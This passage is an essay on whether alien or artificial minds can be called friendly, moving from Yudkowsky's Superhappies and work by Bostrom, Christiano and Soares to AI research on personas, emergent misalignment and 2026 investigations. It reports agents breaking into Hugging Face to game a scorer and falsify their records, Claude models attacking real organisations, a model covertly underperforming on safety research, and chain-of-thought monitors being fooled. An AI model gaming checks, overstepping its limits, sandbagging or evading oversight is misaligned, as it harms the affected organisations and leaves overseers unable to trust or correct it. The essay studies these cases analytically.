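One answer is that a friendly mind acts on people only with their consent. John Stuart Mill gave a well-known exception in *On Liberty* (1859). A bystander may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall in the river. The bystander corrects only the man's mistake about the bridge, while the Superhappies want to change what humans wish for. When Akon objects that humans chose to live with pain, the Lady 3rd replies, "That matters less to our values than to yours."

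In *The Super Happy People*, the Lady 3rd's better reply is that whatever theories adults may have about why suffering matters, a child in pain has none and only wants the pain to stop. Human parents give a baby medicine without waiting for its consent, and a rule requiring consent cannot guide them. It is also unclear who could consent for a species. Akon says he cannot speak for everyone, and the Lady 3rd takes his decision as evidence of what other human leaders would decide.

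Consent given after a change does little to justify the change if the change produced the consent. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, imagines parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee this choice. They might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. The grown child's delight in farming would not show that the injection was acceptable, because the serum would have produced that delight whether or not farming suited the child. For the same reason, we could not defend the Superhappies on the grounds that everyone will thank them afterwards.

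A reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested a gentler bargain, in which people would be born with pain switched off but could switch it on if they chose. This would answer the argument about children while leaving adults the choice. Some parents would object because it would still change human childhood. But a mind that cared about both the child's suffering and the adult's freedom would at least have proposed something like it.

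#### Welfare

Another answer is that a mind is friendly if it makes people better off, whatever they say at the time. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse, should probably accept the Superhappies' offer, and some of Yudkowsky's readers favoured accepting it. Many people are repelled because they imagine something like a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, which does nothing and wants nothing else. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* objects that the Superhappies have friends, create new things and travel through space hoping to meet someone new.

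That is a fair defence of the Superhappies' lives, but their offer would change ours. Some things that people value may depend on pain or embarrassment in ways nobody has worked out. Another reader pointed out a practical problem, which is that people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing. The Superhappies could presumably supply a painless alarm, but the example shows how easily someone might remove something that looks purely bad and only later discover its purpose.

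If well-being means getting what you want, the welfare test gives no stable answer, because the operation changes what people want. Before the operation, a settler might score a painless life at 30 and her present one at 60. A week afterwards, she might score the painless life at 95 and her old one at 10. She would refuse the operation beforehand and refuse to have it reversed later. We can't settle which of her scores counts by measuring her well-being again.

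#### Reflective endorsement

A more promising test is whether people would accept the change if they knew more and thought longer, which is the idea behind coherent extrapolated volition. It distinguishes two cases that the other tests do not. Suppose a family forces a man with a drug addiction into treatment, and he is grateful a year later. He had often wished he could stop, and treatment helped him do so. But the child had no wish to farm before the serum. Reflection has to start from what people already care about, and it must not include a step that itself makes them accept the change.

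Nobody in the story, including the Superhappies, knows whether humans would accept the offer on reflection. The Lady 3rd admits that the Superhappies are still trying to understand why humans prefer pleasure but also defend theories that make pain worthwhile. One reader thought people might simply be reluctant to remove pain because they do not know how to do it without damaging other things they value. The Lady 3rd gives a similar excuse for her own species, which had not taken the trouble to remove pain from its empathy.

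The Superhappies seem to be acting too soon with humanity. They have a reason to hurry with the Babyeaters, whose children are dying, but they are content to leave humanity alone for several weeks while they deal with the Babyeaters. A caring mind that had time to wait would try to understand why people object before removing their ability to do so.

Even correctly predicting what people would want may not be enough. A man might be right that a woman would agree to marry him if she thought about it long enough, but he still needs her to agree. When people can decide for themselves, a friendly mind also needs their actual agreement. Reflective endorsement is more useful for deciding how to treat those who can't yet decide, such as infants.

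### Friendly to whom

The Superhappies' arrival is the best thing that has ever happened to Babyeater children, but it led to the deaths of the adults on the destroyed ship.

Calling the Superhappies friendly without saying to whom hides the difference between rescue and paternalism. When the Superhappies stop a Babyeater from eating its child, they act for the child, who is begging for help. When they take away an adult human's capacity for embarrassment, they claim to help only the person who is objecting. In a comment on the novelist Peter Watts's post *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a reader argued that the Babyeaters were simply wrong, because the suffering they caused far outweighed the benefits. But the case for rescue requires only a victim with an interest in staying alive and someone able to help. It holds even if the Babyeaters reject the reader's weighing of suffering against benefits,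 or don't mean what humans mean by "good".

The humans who would exist after the bargain also have a stake in it. They would probably be happy and consider the Superhappies their benefactors, although most people alive before the bargain would be horrified by what humans had become. Whether their existence would be a good outcome depends partly on whether they would be good successors to present humans, a question writers on AI have asked about machines.

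### Good successors

In "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?" (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two properties that people often conflate. An AI is a moral patient if what happens to it matters for its own sake, and it is a good successor if we could be glad to hand over the future to it. An AI could suffer terribly and still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. We should avoid hurting such an AI, but we should not give it control of the future.

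Christiano thought people were too ready to welcome AI successors because they pictured AIs as children. He suggested that corporations were an equally accurate comparison. People create corporations too, and corporations can pursue aims that nobody would want to see dominate the future.

He also explored a way to choose a successor that need not share human values. We might simulate the evolution of a civilisation and look at how it treats minds in its power. If it would hand over control to creatures like us when we were in its power, we might do the same for it, as part of a policy of generosity that benefits both kinds of civilisation on average. The idea is ingenious, but the simulation would have to be convincing, because a civilisation that suspected it was in one would have every reason to look generous, as any patient hostile mind would. Running the test could also create billions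 of beings who suffer.

### Aliens, humans and machines

In 2022, the AI researcher Nate Soares wrote that he wanted a future full of strange minds but expected most AIs to make bad successors. He ranked four futures from best to worst. The first was shaped by what humanity would want on reflection, with the help of superintelligence. In the second, humans never build superintelligence. The third was shaped by what a randomly chosen alien species would want on reflection, and the fourth by a randomly chosen misaligned AI. He guessed that the value dropped by a large factor at each step.

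Soares placed aliens above AIs because he thought evolution was more likely to produce creatures somewhat like us. An evolved species might have offspring, companions and perhaps feelings, while AI training might produce a mind that wanted only to cover the universe with some tiny repeated shape. He thought there was about a 90% chance that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He stressed that his figures were rough guesses, and they rest on theories of consciousness and evolution that he only sketched. His ranking of AIs is especially open to doubt for systems that learn from human writing, because they have a source of human-like values that a mind trained only to win games would lack.

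Soares also noticed that sharing some of our values can make a mind more dangerous. A paperclip maximizer has no interest in human feelings, so it would have no reason to improve or torment us. A species that cares about pleasure and pain might produce a wonderful future or an appalling one. The Superhappies, for example, want to remake humans only because they care about something that humans care about too.

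Soares did not think that welcoming strange minds meant treating all values as equally good. He called his outlook cosmopolitan, meaning that it includes concern for minds of every kind, and held that this concern is itself a human value. Critics might be suspicious of an outlook that claims to be impartial but ranks a human-shaped future first. Soares would reply that a person can sincerely reject nationalism without finding a standard outside all nations. This reply defends the outlook against the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that aliens should accept his ranking, and he did not claim that they should.

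The debate over AI successors became more public in 2025. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that succession to digital or augmented humans was inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no unified leadership to prevent it, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will tend to gain power. He added that people could choose to see such AIs as offspring and be proud of them. Even if all four claims are right, they show only who will be in charge. Pride would be appropriate if the successors were good, and Christiano's comparison with corporations is a reason not to assume they will be.

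Later that year the researcher Jan Kulveit suggested in "The Memetics of AI Successionism" that ideas like these spread partly because they are comforting. Someone who builds AI and fears that it will replace humanity can feel better by deciding that replacement would be fine. Kulveit may be right about the view's appeal, but a comforting belief can still be true. We still have to judge the case for a particular successor by what that successor would do.

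### The cosmic host

All these tests use human standards, even if generous ones, and Bostrom asks whether that is too narrow. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, the operators of a simulation in which we live, or a god. Its members might have developed shared norms, as countries did with the Geneva Conventions.

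Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. Prudentially, the host might treat us according to how we behave. Morally, the norms might be part of what morality consists in. Even if they are not, we might owe them some deference, as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked for it, even if she is strong enough to close it. There may also be moral truths independent of anyone's wishes, and it would be odd to expect our species, with its troubled history, to know them better than minds that surpass us in almost every other field. He concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen": modest, cooperative and willing to respect the host's norms.

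The obvious objection is that nobody knows what the host's norms are. Bostrom accepts that we often lack knowledge of them, and that the host might be divided or in conflict with itself. The passenger knows about the window because the others have told her, but humans would have to guess at the norms, and they might well guess that the norms match their own. The Babyeaters did this in their fiction, where wise elder aliens explain that no species can learn to cooperate without eating its young.

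A harder objection is that the norms might exist and be terrible. A houseguest should take off her shoes if her hosts ask, but if they ask her to eat the children, she should refuse and call for help. Bostrom considers that most members of the cosmic host might be AIs that escaped their makers' control and happen to share a goal. They might then prefer that our own AI escape as well. By his own orthogonality thesis, their superior intelligence would not guarantee that this preference was good. Soares denied that any value system is built into the universe, and added that even if one were, that would not by itself be a reason to follow it.

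Bostrom's proposal is more persuasive as advice about attitude. A superintelligence that took only a modest share of resources and avoided imposing itself on strangers would be a better neighbour under a wide range of possible norms, and humans would lose little by its restraint if there turned out to be no host. But the proposal doesn't help the settlers decide whether to let the intelligence alter their brains, and they would be wrong to give in merely because it has more powerful allies.

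### Where tolerance ends

Soares imagined a species of ant-people who would gladly kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but who trade peacefully because humans are well defended. He thought we could be fond of them anyway. Tolerating them means accepting that they will go on living in ways we find repulsive, but we don't have to share their values, believe that they wish us well or leave ourselves undefended.

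He then supposed that the ant-people were about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentle species too undeveloped to defend itself. He would not care less about the Fuzzies to reach a compromise with the ant-people, but he would try to buy the Fuzzies' safety before fighting for it, because war wastes so much. So tolerance has a limit when a way of life has victims who cannot leave it, though even then not every kind of intervention is justified.

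By this standard, part of the Superhappies' plan for the Babyeaters is defensible. Changing the life cycle so that the young are not self-aware when their parents eat them would end the killing of thinking beings and let the adults keep their most sacred custom. This is better than any of the human crew's plans, which were to exterminate the Babyeaters, imprison them or leave the children to die. Abolishing embarrassment among Babyeater adults or humans would not protect any children.

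The same limit applies to humans when they are the stronger side. A reader of *The Super Happy People* opposed war with the Babyeaters partly because the next species might be stronger than us and dislike our values as much as we dislike the Babyeaters' values. If humans want such a species to explain itself, wait for an answer and change only what it must to protect a victim, they have a reason to treat the Babyeaters that way first.

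## How alien language models are, and how their motives have been judged

The Superhappies state their values plainly and do not lie, so the humans who meet them can at least argue about the values they actually hold. Language models also generate descriptions of their values in fluent human prose when asked, but researchers disagree about whether anything like a human psychology produces those descriptions. If not, it may be a mistake to call a model reckless or dishonest.

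### Reasons to think the models are alien

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". Engineers repeat one simple adjustment an enormous number of times, which produces a system that nobody planned in detail. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists do in brains, but they cannot fully describe what the whole system does. Because training is so unlike the process that produces human minds, Pachocki concludes that we can't assume a model follows human principles, or extends them to new situations as a human would.

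The second, less obvious worry is that a model may not apply what it learned in training to new situations. A child who learns not to steal sweets will usually understand, without another lesson, that she should not steal a car. Pachocki's example of a model failing to do this comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but they ignored other limits and went against the spirit of what training had taught them elsewhere. This is less alien than it first appears, since a human burglar may also refuse to hurt anyone.

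Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training a mind to behave in a certain way does not make it want what its trainers want. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what selection had rewarded would have been unlikely to predict this. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting something strange that coincided with helpfulness during training. Its human-sounding conversation would offer little reassurance about what it wants, because a sober actor can convincingly play a drunk.

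The comparison shows that a mind's goals can surprise anyone who looks only at how it arose, but we can learn less from it about how strange a language model's goals will be. Our ancestors had no description of what natural selection was selecting for, whereas a model's training text contains many descriptions of what people want and why. A taste for sucralose, though hard to predict from natural selection, is also easy to understand once explained.

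### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, start from the same training process but describe language models as much less alien (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They argue that a network that learns to continue human writing has to learn about the people in it. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue this story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. During pre-training it therefore learns to simulate a great many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and the AIs of science fiction.

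Later training selects one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and refines it. Someone who talks to Claude is dealing with something like a character in a story the network is writing. The network may have no goals of its own, but the Assistant can have goals in the way David does. Marks and colleagues think we can often predict what the Assistant will do by reasoning about it as we would about a person.

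Some of the evidence is odd behaviour that nobody seems to have trained into the models. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini models have expressed extreme distress over difficult programming tasks.

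Researchers have also looked inside the networks at activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it works. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to traits. For example, some are active when the model reads about sarcastic or secretive people, and if researchers strengthen one of these, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive too. Another pattern, which distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, already exists in models that have had only pre-training, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

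Models also make mistakes that few people would make, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare this to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know any better. That may well be right, but it makes the persona theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a persona and much of the remaining behaviour can be explained as the model playing a persona badly.

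### Emergent misalignment

The persona model is most useful for explaining a result that surprised many researchers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

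In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. When the team kept the flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared. A model trained to comply with harmful requests gave few misaligned answers to the general questions, while the one trained on flawed code still refused most harmful requests. So training on flawed code had done something other than remove the model's safety training.

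Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of character would give each answer in the training examples. Bayes' theorem roughly describes how this could work.

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a helpful one to supply flawed code unasked. Each example then multiplies the odds by ten, and four examples make them even. But if a user asks for flawed code for a class, a helpful character is just as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so no number of such examples will change the odds.

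Taken literally, this calculation implies that after thousands of examples the model should be certain that the Assistant is malicious, yet most of its answers were still harmless. One reason may be that other characters, such as a careless or sarcastic programmer, also write flawed code. Marks and colleagues also think it goes too far to treat training purely as an update of this kind.

They cite two results that support the general idea. Miles Wang and his colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way, and found an internal pattern they called the "toxic persona". The misaligned behaviour got worse when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. In another experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds then gave the number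 of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

If this explanation is right, the misaligned model's values are familiar, because they come from human villains, but the way it acquired them is much less so. A programmer who spent a month writing careless code would not start to admire tyrants. So a model can have recognisably human traits and still change in ways we would not expect of a person.

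### A secret goal from fiction

Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the first words of its private reasoning for it: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned to keep the conversation away from the subject, and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer.

Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The paperclip maximizer is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Claude's training data probably mentioned it many times. The opening words of this text required a secret goal, so the model supplied the one an AI in such a story would likely have. A reader who saw only the model's part of the text might take it for a confession.

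This answer is therefore poor evidence that Claude wanted to make paperclips. It also isn't evidence that Claude had no secret goal, since a model with a different aim could have completed the sentence the same way.

### Whether anything lies behind the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. A popular image among AI researchers shows the network as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals. It could stop doing so in a situation unlike any in its training. At the other extreme is the view that the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own.

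Between these two is the idea of a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character will speak. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character is dishonest, but the system still misleads its users. Someone who only checked whether each character was honest would miss this.

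There is some evidence against the idea of a fully formed monster inside the model. When researchers give a trained model text that isn't laid out as a conversation, it usually continues the text much as it would have after pre-training alone. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a bare request for a poem about cats with what looked like the rest of a computer file containing that request. If a network had strong purposes of its own, we might expect it to show them in such text, though it could also have reasons to wait.

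A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests the opposite. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to toss a coin. The model would calculate a dice probability if the coin landed heads and help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It assigned a probability of 88% to "heads" and 1% to "tails". Across many versions of the test, the same network after pre-training alone typically assigned about 50% to each result.

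The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The network itself might have taken on those preferences. Alternatively, it might have learned to tell stories in which things go as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters. In all three cases, most people share the preference, so the experiment is little evidence that the network's own goals are alien.

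Future models may be different. Reinforcement learning has taught networks to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, which shows that goal-directed behaviour does not need a persona. Marks and colleagues expect a language model to reuse the characters it already has, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They allow that much more reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency, but they did not notice the persona model becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially. Pachocki, who is less hopeful, thinks that if developers train a model with a well-behaved persona hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts to fit whatever it is trying to achieve.

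### Ideas with no human name

Even a model with a human-like character might think partly in concepts that people lack. Pierucci and colleagues call these xeno-representations and compare the problem to the one facing Lem's scientists on Solaris. Researchers might be able to find and manipulate such a representation without being able to translate it.

Their argument that there is room for such things relies on counting:

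1. At any moment, a network's internal state is a list of activations.
2. A property is any set of such states. "The model is representing Paris" picks out one set, but most sets have no obvious meaning.
3. Every description, whether in words, equations or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. We could arrange all possible finite strings in a single numbered list.
4. In the mathematical ideal, a network has infinitely many possible states. A theorem by Georg Cantor then implies that no numbered list can include every set of them. So there are properties that no finite description picks out.

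Real networks have a finite number of states, so in principle someone could describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list would usually be far too long. Ten units that can each be on or off have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible states, and therefore 2<sup>1,024</sup>, or about 10<sup>308</sup>, properties. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about 10<sup>148</sup> descriptions of up to 100 characters, so nearly all the properties of this tiny network have no description that short.

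The same calculation applies to ten light switches, which do not represent anything. It counts sets of states and ignores what training does to a network. Pierucci and colleagues say that a pattern is a representation only if it reliably tracks something and affects what the model computes. The vast majority of the counted sets are arbitrary and do neither. The argument therefore shows only that xeno-representations are possible.

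So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models. That is to be expected from training on human writing, but Pierucci and colleagues suspect the search methods also contribute. Researchers typically choose a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and then look for a matching pattern. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that the patterns easiest to read may be the ones that survive from pre-training.

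*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concepts that people don't naturally use from alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. It suggests that research into how neural networks work depends on a conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to what a model does. The conjecture could be true of a model full of unfamiliar concepts, as long as people could learn them with a good explanation.

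To find a xeno-representation, researchers would look for a pattern that recurs in many contexts, then strengthen or suppress it and compare the effects with those of random changes of similar size. The pattern would be a good candidate if its effects were stable but every attempt to name it failed. Pierucci and colleagues imagine one that is active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids the expected final chord, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "An overturned expectation" roughly describes all three, but the pattern might represent something more exact. Their examples are all hypothetical, and if researchers did fail to name a real pattern, it might only be because nobody had thought of the right word yet.

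If strengthening a pattern without a name made an agent more likely to hurt people, the agent's developers would have good reason to suppress the pattern, even if they could not say whether it was related to malice.

### Whether models converge

These systems would all be easier to interpret if separately trained models came to represent the world in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models tend towards a single statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even if they learned from different material, such as images and text.

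According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenged the strongest version of this claim. When they adjusted the usual similarity measures for model size, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker. The models still agreed about which things are close neighbours. Two models might both place cats next to dogs, for example, but disagree about how far animals are from music. Gröger, Wen and Brbić call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

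Pierucci and colleagues point out that neither view shows that people can understand what the models have in common, because two models could converge on the same xeno-representation. They also mention the hypothesis that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match the responses of human brains, which would make convergence on a xeno-representation less likely. Even if every model arrived at our picture of the world, we could not conclude that it shared our values, since a paperclip maximizer would also benefit from an accurate picture.

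### The Hugging Face break-in

Two investigations published in 2026 tried to work out why particular models had behaved badly. Both drew on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

The first concerned the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' motives with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

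METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it into passing them. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI was running no such check, and they could have earned full marks by submitting those answers. This mistake makes METR's account more convincing, because agents who only wanted the answers would have had no reason to continue once they had them.

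"Concealment" describes some of what the agents did. At least 20% of those in METR's sample showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying parts of them, mostly in small tests. In every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human. They discussed these plans openly in their chains of thought and showed no interest in altering those, even though a scorer with full access would have seen them. A human cheat would be unlikely to leave a written account of the plan where the examiner could find it. But a false record can mislead a human reader even if the agent didn't intend it to, and METR could not rule out having missed more skilful forgeries.

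Some agents appeared generous to each other. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One wrote that its "gut" was against giving up its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead. The persona model would predict this sort of language. But "generous" may not be the right word, since the agents were copies of a few models with much the same aim, and other agents sometimes pressed the volunteers hard to take part.

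Whatever concern the agents had for each other did not extend far beyond the group. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. In people, we would call this pattern loyalty to insiders and callousness towards outsiders, and that description fits the agents fairly well. However, it depends heavily on their written reasoning. METR had to rely on AI systems to read much of that reasoning, although it said they were often unreliable, and it could not question the main model involved.

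### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic investigated a similar subject using more experiments. In four incidents, Claude models attacked real organisations during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. On July 30, Anthropic attributed the attacks to a "false belief" that the targets were part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, it acknowledged that it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion about Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude had written.

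The new verdict was that the models had shown "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public. In its chain of thought, it clearly recognised evidence of a real system at only about 1% of its actions. When the investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to be real. So the model could recognise real systems, but something about its situation had stopped it from doing so.

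The investigators also reran the model from just before it committed to the plan, with different evidence. Stronger signs that the target was a real system raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. It abandoned the plan every time only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

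A person is reckless if they see a serious risk to others and take it anyway. That description fits Mythos 5 best soon after it chose its plan. When investigators paused the record at that point and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That figure fell close to zero as the work went on. A person with the same record would look more like someone who had persuaded himself that there was no risk.

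Another experiment suggests a simpler cause. Researchers reminded the model to stay within its task. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped immediately 90% of the time, but when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Few people would lose track of an instruction that quickly. The apparent rationalisation may partly be a tendency to continue the pattern of the recent text. If so, "biased reasoning" describes the behaviour correctly but doesn't explain it.

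The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely show that models can act similarly for very different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack, and it was much less likely to proceed when investigators added signs that it lacked permission. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but this is weak evidence of a conscience, because when the investigators reran the ending, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

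Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. But Mythos 5 admitted the possibility of harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply. This fits awkwardly with the apparent openness, though Anthropic considers the effect modest.

Investigators also used a tool that translates activations into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested that they were real. Such tools can invent things, and Anthropic regards the results as weak evidence. Pierucci and colleagues discuss the incident as an example of how hard it is to work out what a model understood, and do not present it as evidence of a xeno-representation.

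### Poor work without an explanation

In the third investigation, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research than it could, without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

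This comparison would not depend on the model's account of itself. Because the tasks were equally hard, the difference would be good evidence that the description of the work affected how much of it the model did, but it would not show why. The model might have ethical doubts about the research, and even express them in its chain of thought, without those doubts causing the poor work.

If doubt was the reason, the category would fit uncomfortably. An employee who thinks a project is wrong may refuse to work on it. If he instead quietly does the job badly, he may be just as sincere, but his employer can't rely on him. Likewise, the model could be acting from concern for people without being reliably beneficial, since safety research that only looks sound could do a great deal of harm.

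It would also be hard to say whether the model had deceived anyone. Its silence would be enough to mislead the people who depend on its work. But to call this deception in the full human sense, we would have to know that the model was aware of doing less than it could. The persona model allows for either a character who knowingly holds back or a switch to a less capable character who is doing his best.

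### When written reasoning is less dependable

OpenAI has mainly hoped to catch such faults by reading the model's chain of thought. When developers reward a model only for its results, it has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and they can do more without writing their reasoning out.

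A chain of thought can also mislead even when it hides nothing. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read the models' reasoning would have caught the company's earlier incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated persuaded the monitors as well.

This problem affects METR's verdict more than Anthropic's, because METR relied mostly on what the agents wrote to conclude that they wanted to fool a scorer and not a human. The next group of agents might write less, or write with a reader in mind. Anthropic's investigators could check what the model wrote against what it did when they changed its situation, though they still trust written reasoning and answers to questions more than their newer tools. Comparing the model's performance on equally hard tasks would reveal a gap even if it wrote no reasoning.

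Pachocki thinks it may be possible to overcome the difficulties, and hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read activations directly. If written reasoning keeps getting less useful for monitoring, investigators will still be able to establish that a model works less hard on one kind of task, or attacks a target whether or not the target looks real, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the cause was doubt, indifference or habit.

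## How to act when no verdict can be reached

OpenAI may never learn why its model did poor work on safety research, but it still has to decide which tasks to give the model next. The settlers would face the same kind of decision if the intelligence that cleaned their air began to purify the river above the town. They could close their waterworks and rely on the intelligence completely. They could drink the cleaner water but keep testing it and keep the waterworks in repair. Or they could drink from their old wells instead.

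### Choosing without classifying

Suppose the settlers put the probability that the intelligence is friendly at 0.6, indifferent at 0.3 and hostile at 0.1, and score each policy's outcome in each case. If the intelligence is friendly, closing the waterworks would free many people for other jobs. An indifferent one might stop purifying the river without warning, and a hostile one might poison it.

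| Policy | Friendly (0.6) | Indifferent (0.3) | Hostile (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | +10 | −20 | −100 | −10 |
| Limited dealings | +4 | −2 | −10 | +0.8 |
| Refusal | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

As with the coin-flip machine, the expected value weights each outcome by its probability. For full trust, this is (0.6 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) − (0.1 × 100) = −10. Limited dealings have the highest expected value, and if the settlers had acted on the most likely description, "friendly", they would have chosen the worst policy. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, full trust would be best, with an expected value of 8.6 against 3.8 for the next best policy.

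The settlers don't need exact probabilities. If indifference is three times as likely as hostility, limited dealings are best whenever the probability of friendliness is between about 0.44 and 0.86. A settler who puts it at 0.5 and another who puts it at 0.8 can therefore still agree to keep the waterworks.

The scores are harder to defend because nobody knows how much is at stake. Even if the intelligence is 98% likely to be friendly, full trust beats limited dealings only if the loss from a hostile one is smaller than 580. The settlers have no good way to tell whether a poisoned town should count as −100 or −1,000.

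Some losses are also irreversible. The average outcome is a sensible guide for someone who makes many similar choices, since good years can make up for bad ones, but a town that doesn't survive can't recover or learn anything more. Limited dealings let the settlers keep collecting evidence, although good behaviour may not prove good goals.

The calculation also assumes that the intelligence won't react to how the settlers treat it. Suppose a friendly intelligence has probability *r* of taking offence at the testing and becoming hostile. The expected value of limited dealings then falls to 0.8 − 8.4*r*, which is worse than refusal once *r* exceeds one in six, provided that refusal gives no offence. Even if the testing were certain to cause offence, limited dealings would score −7.6, still better than full trust. On these numbers, fear of giving offence might justify keeping away, but it wouldn't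 justify closing the waterworks.

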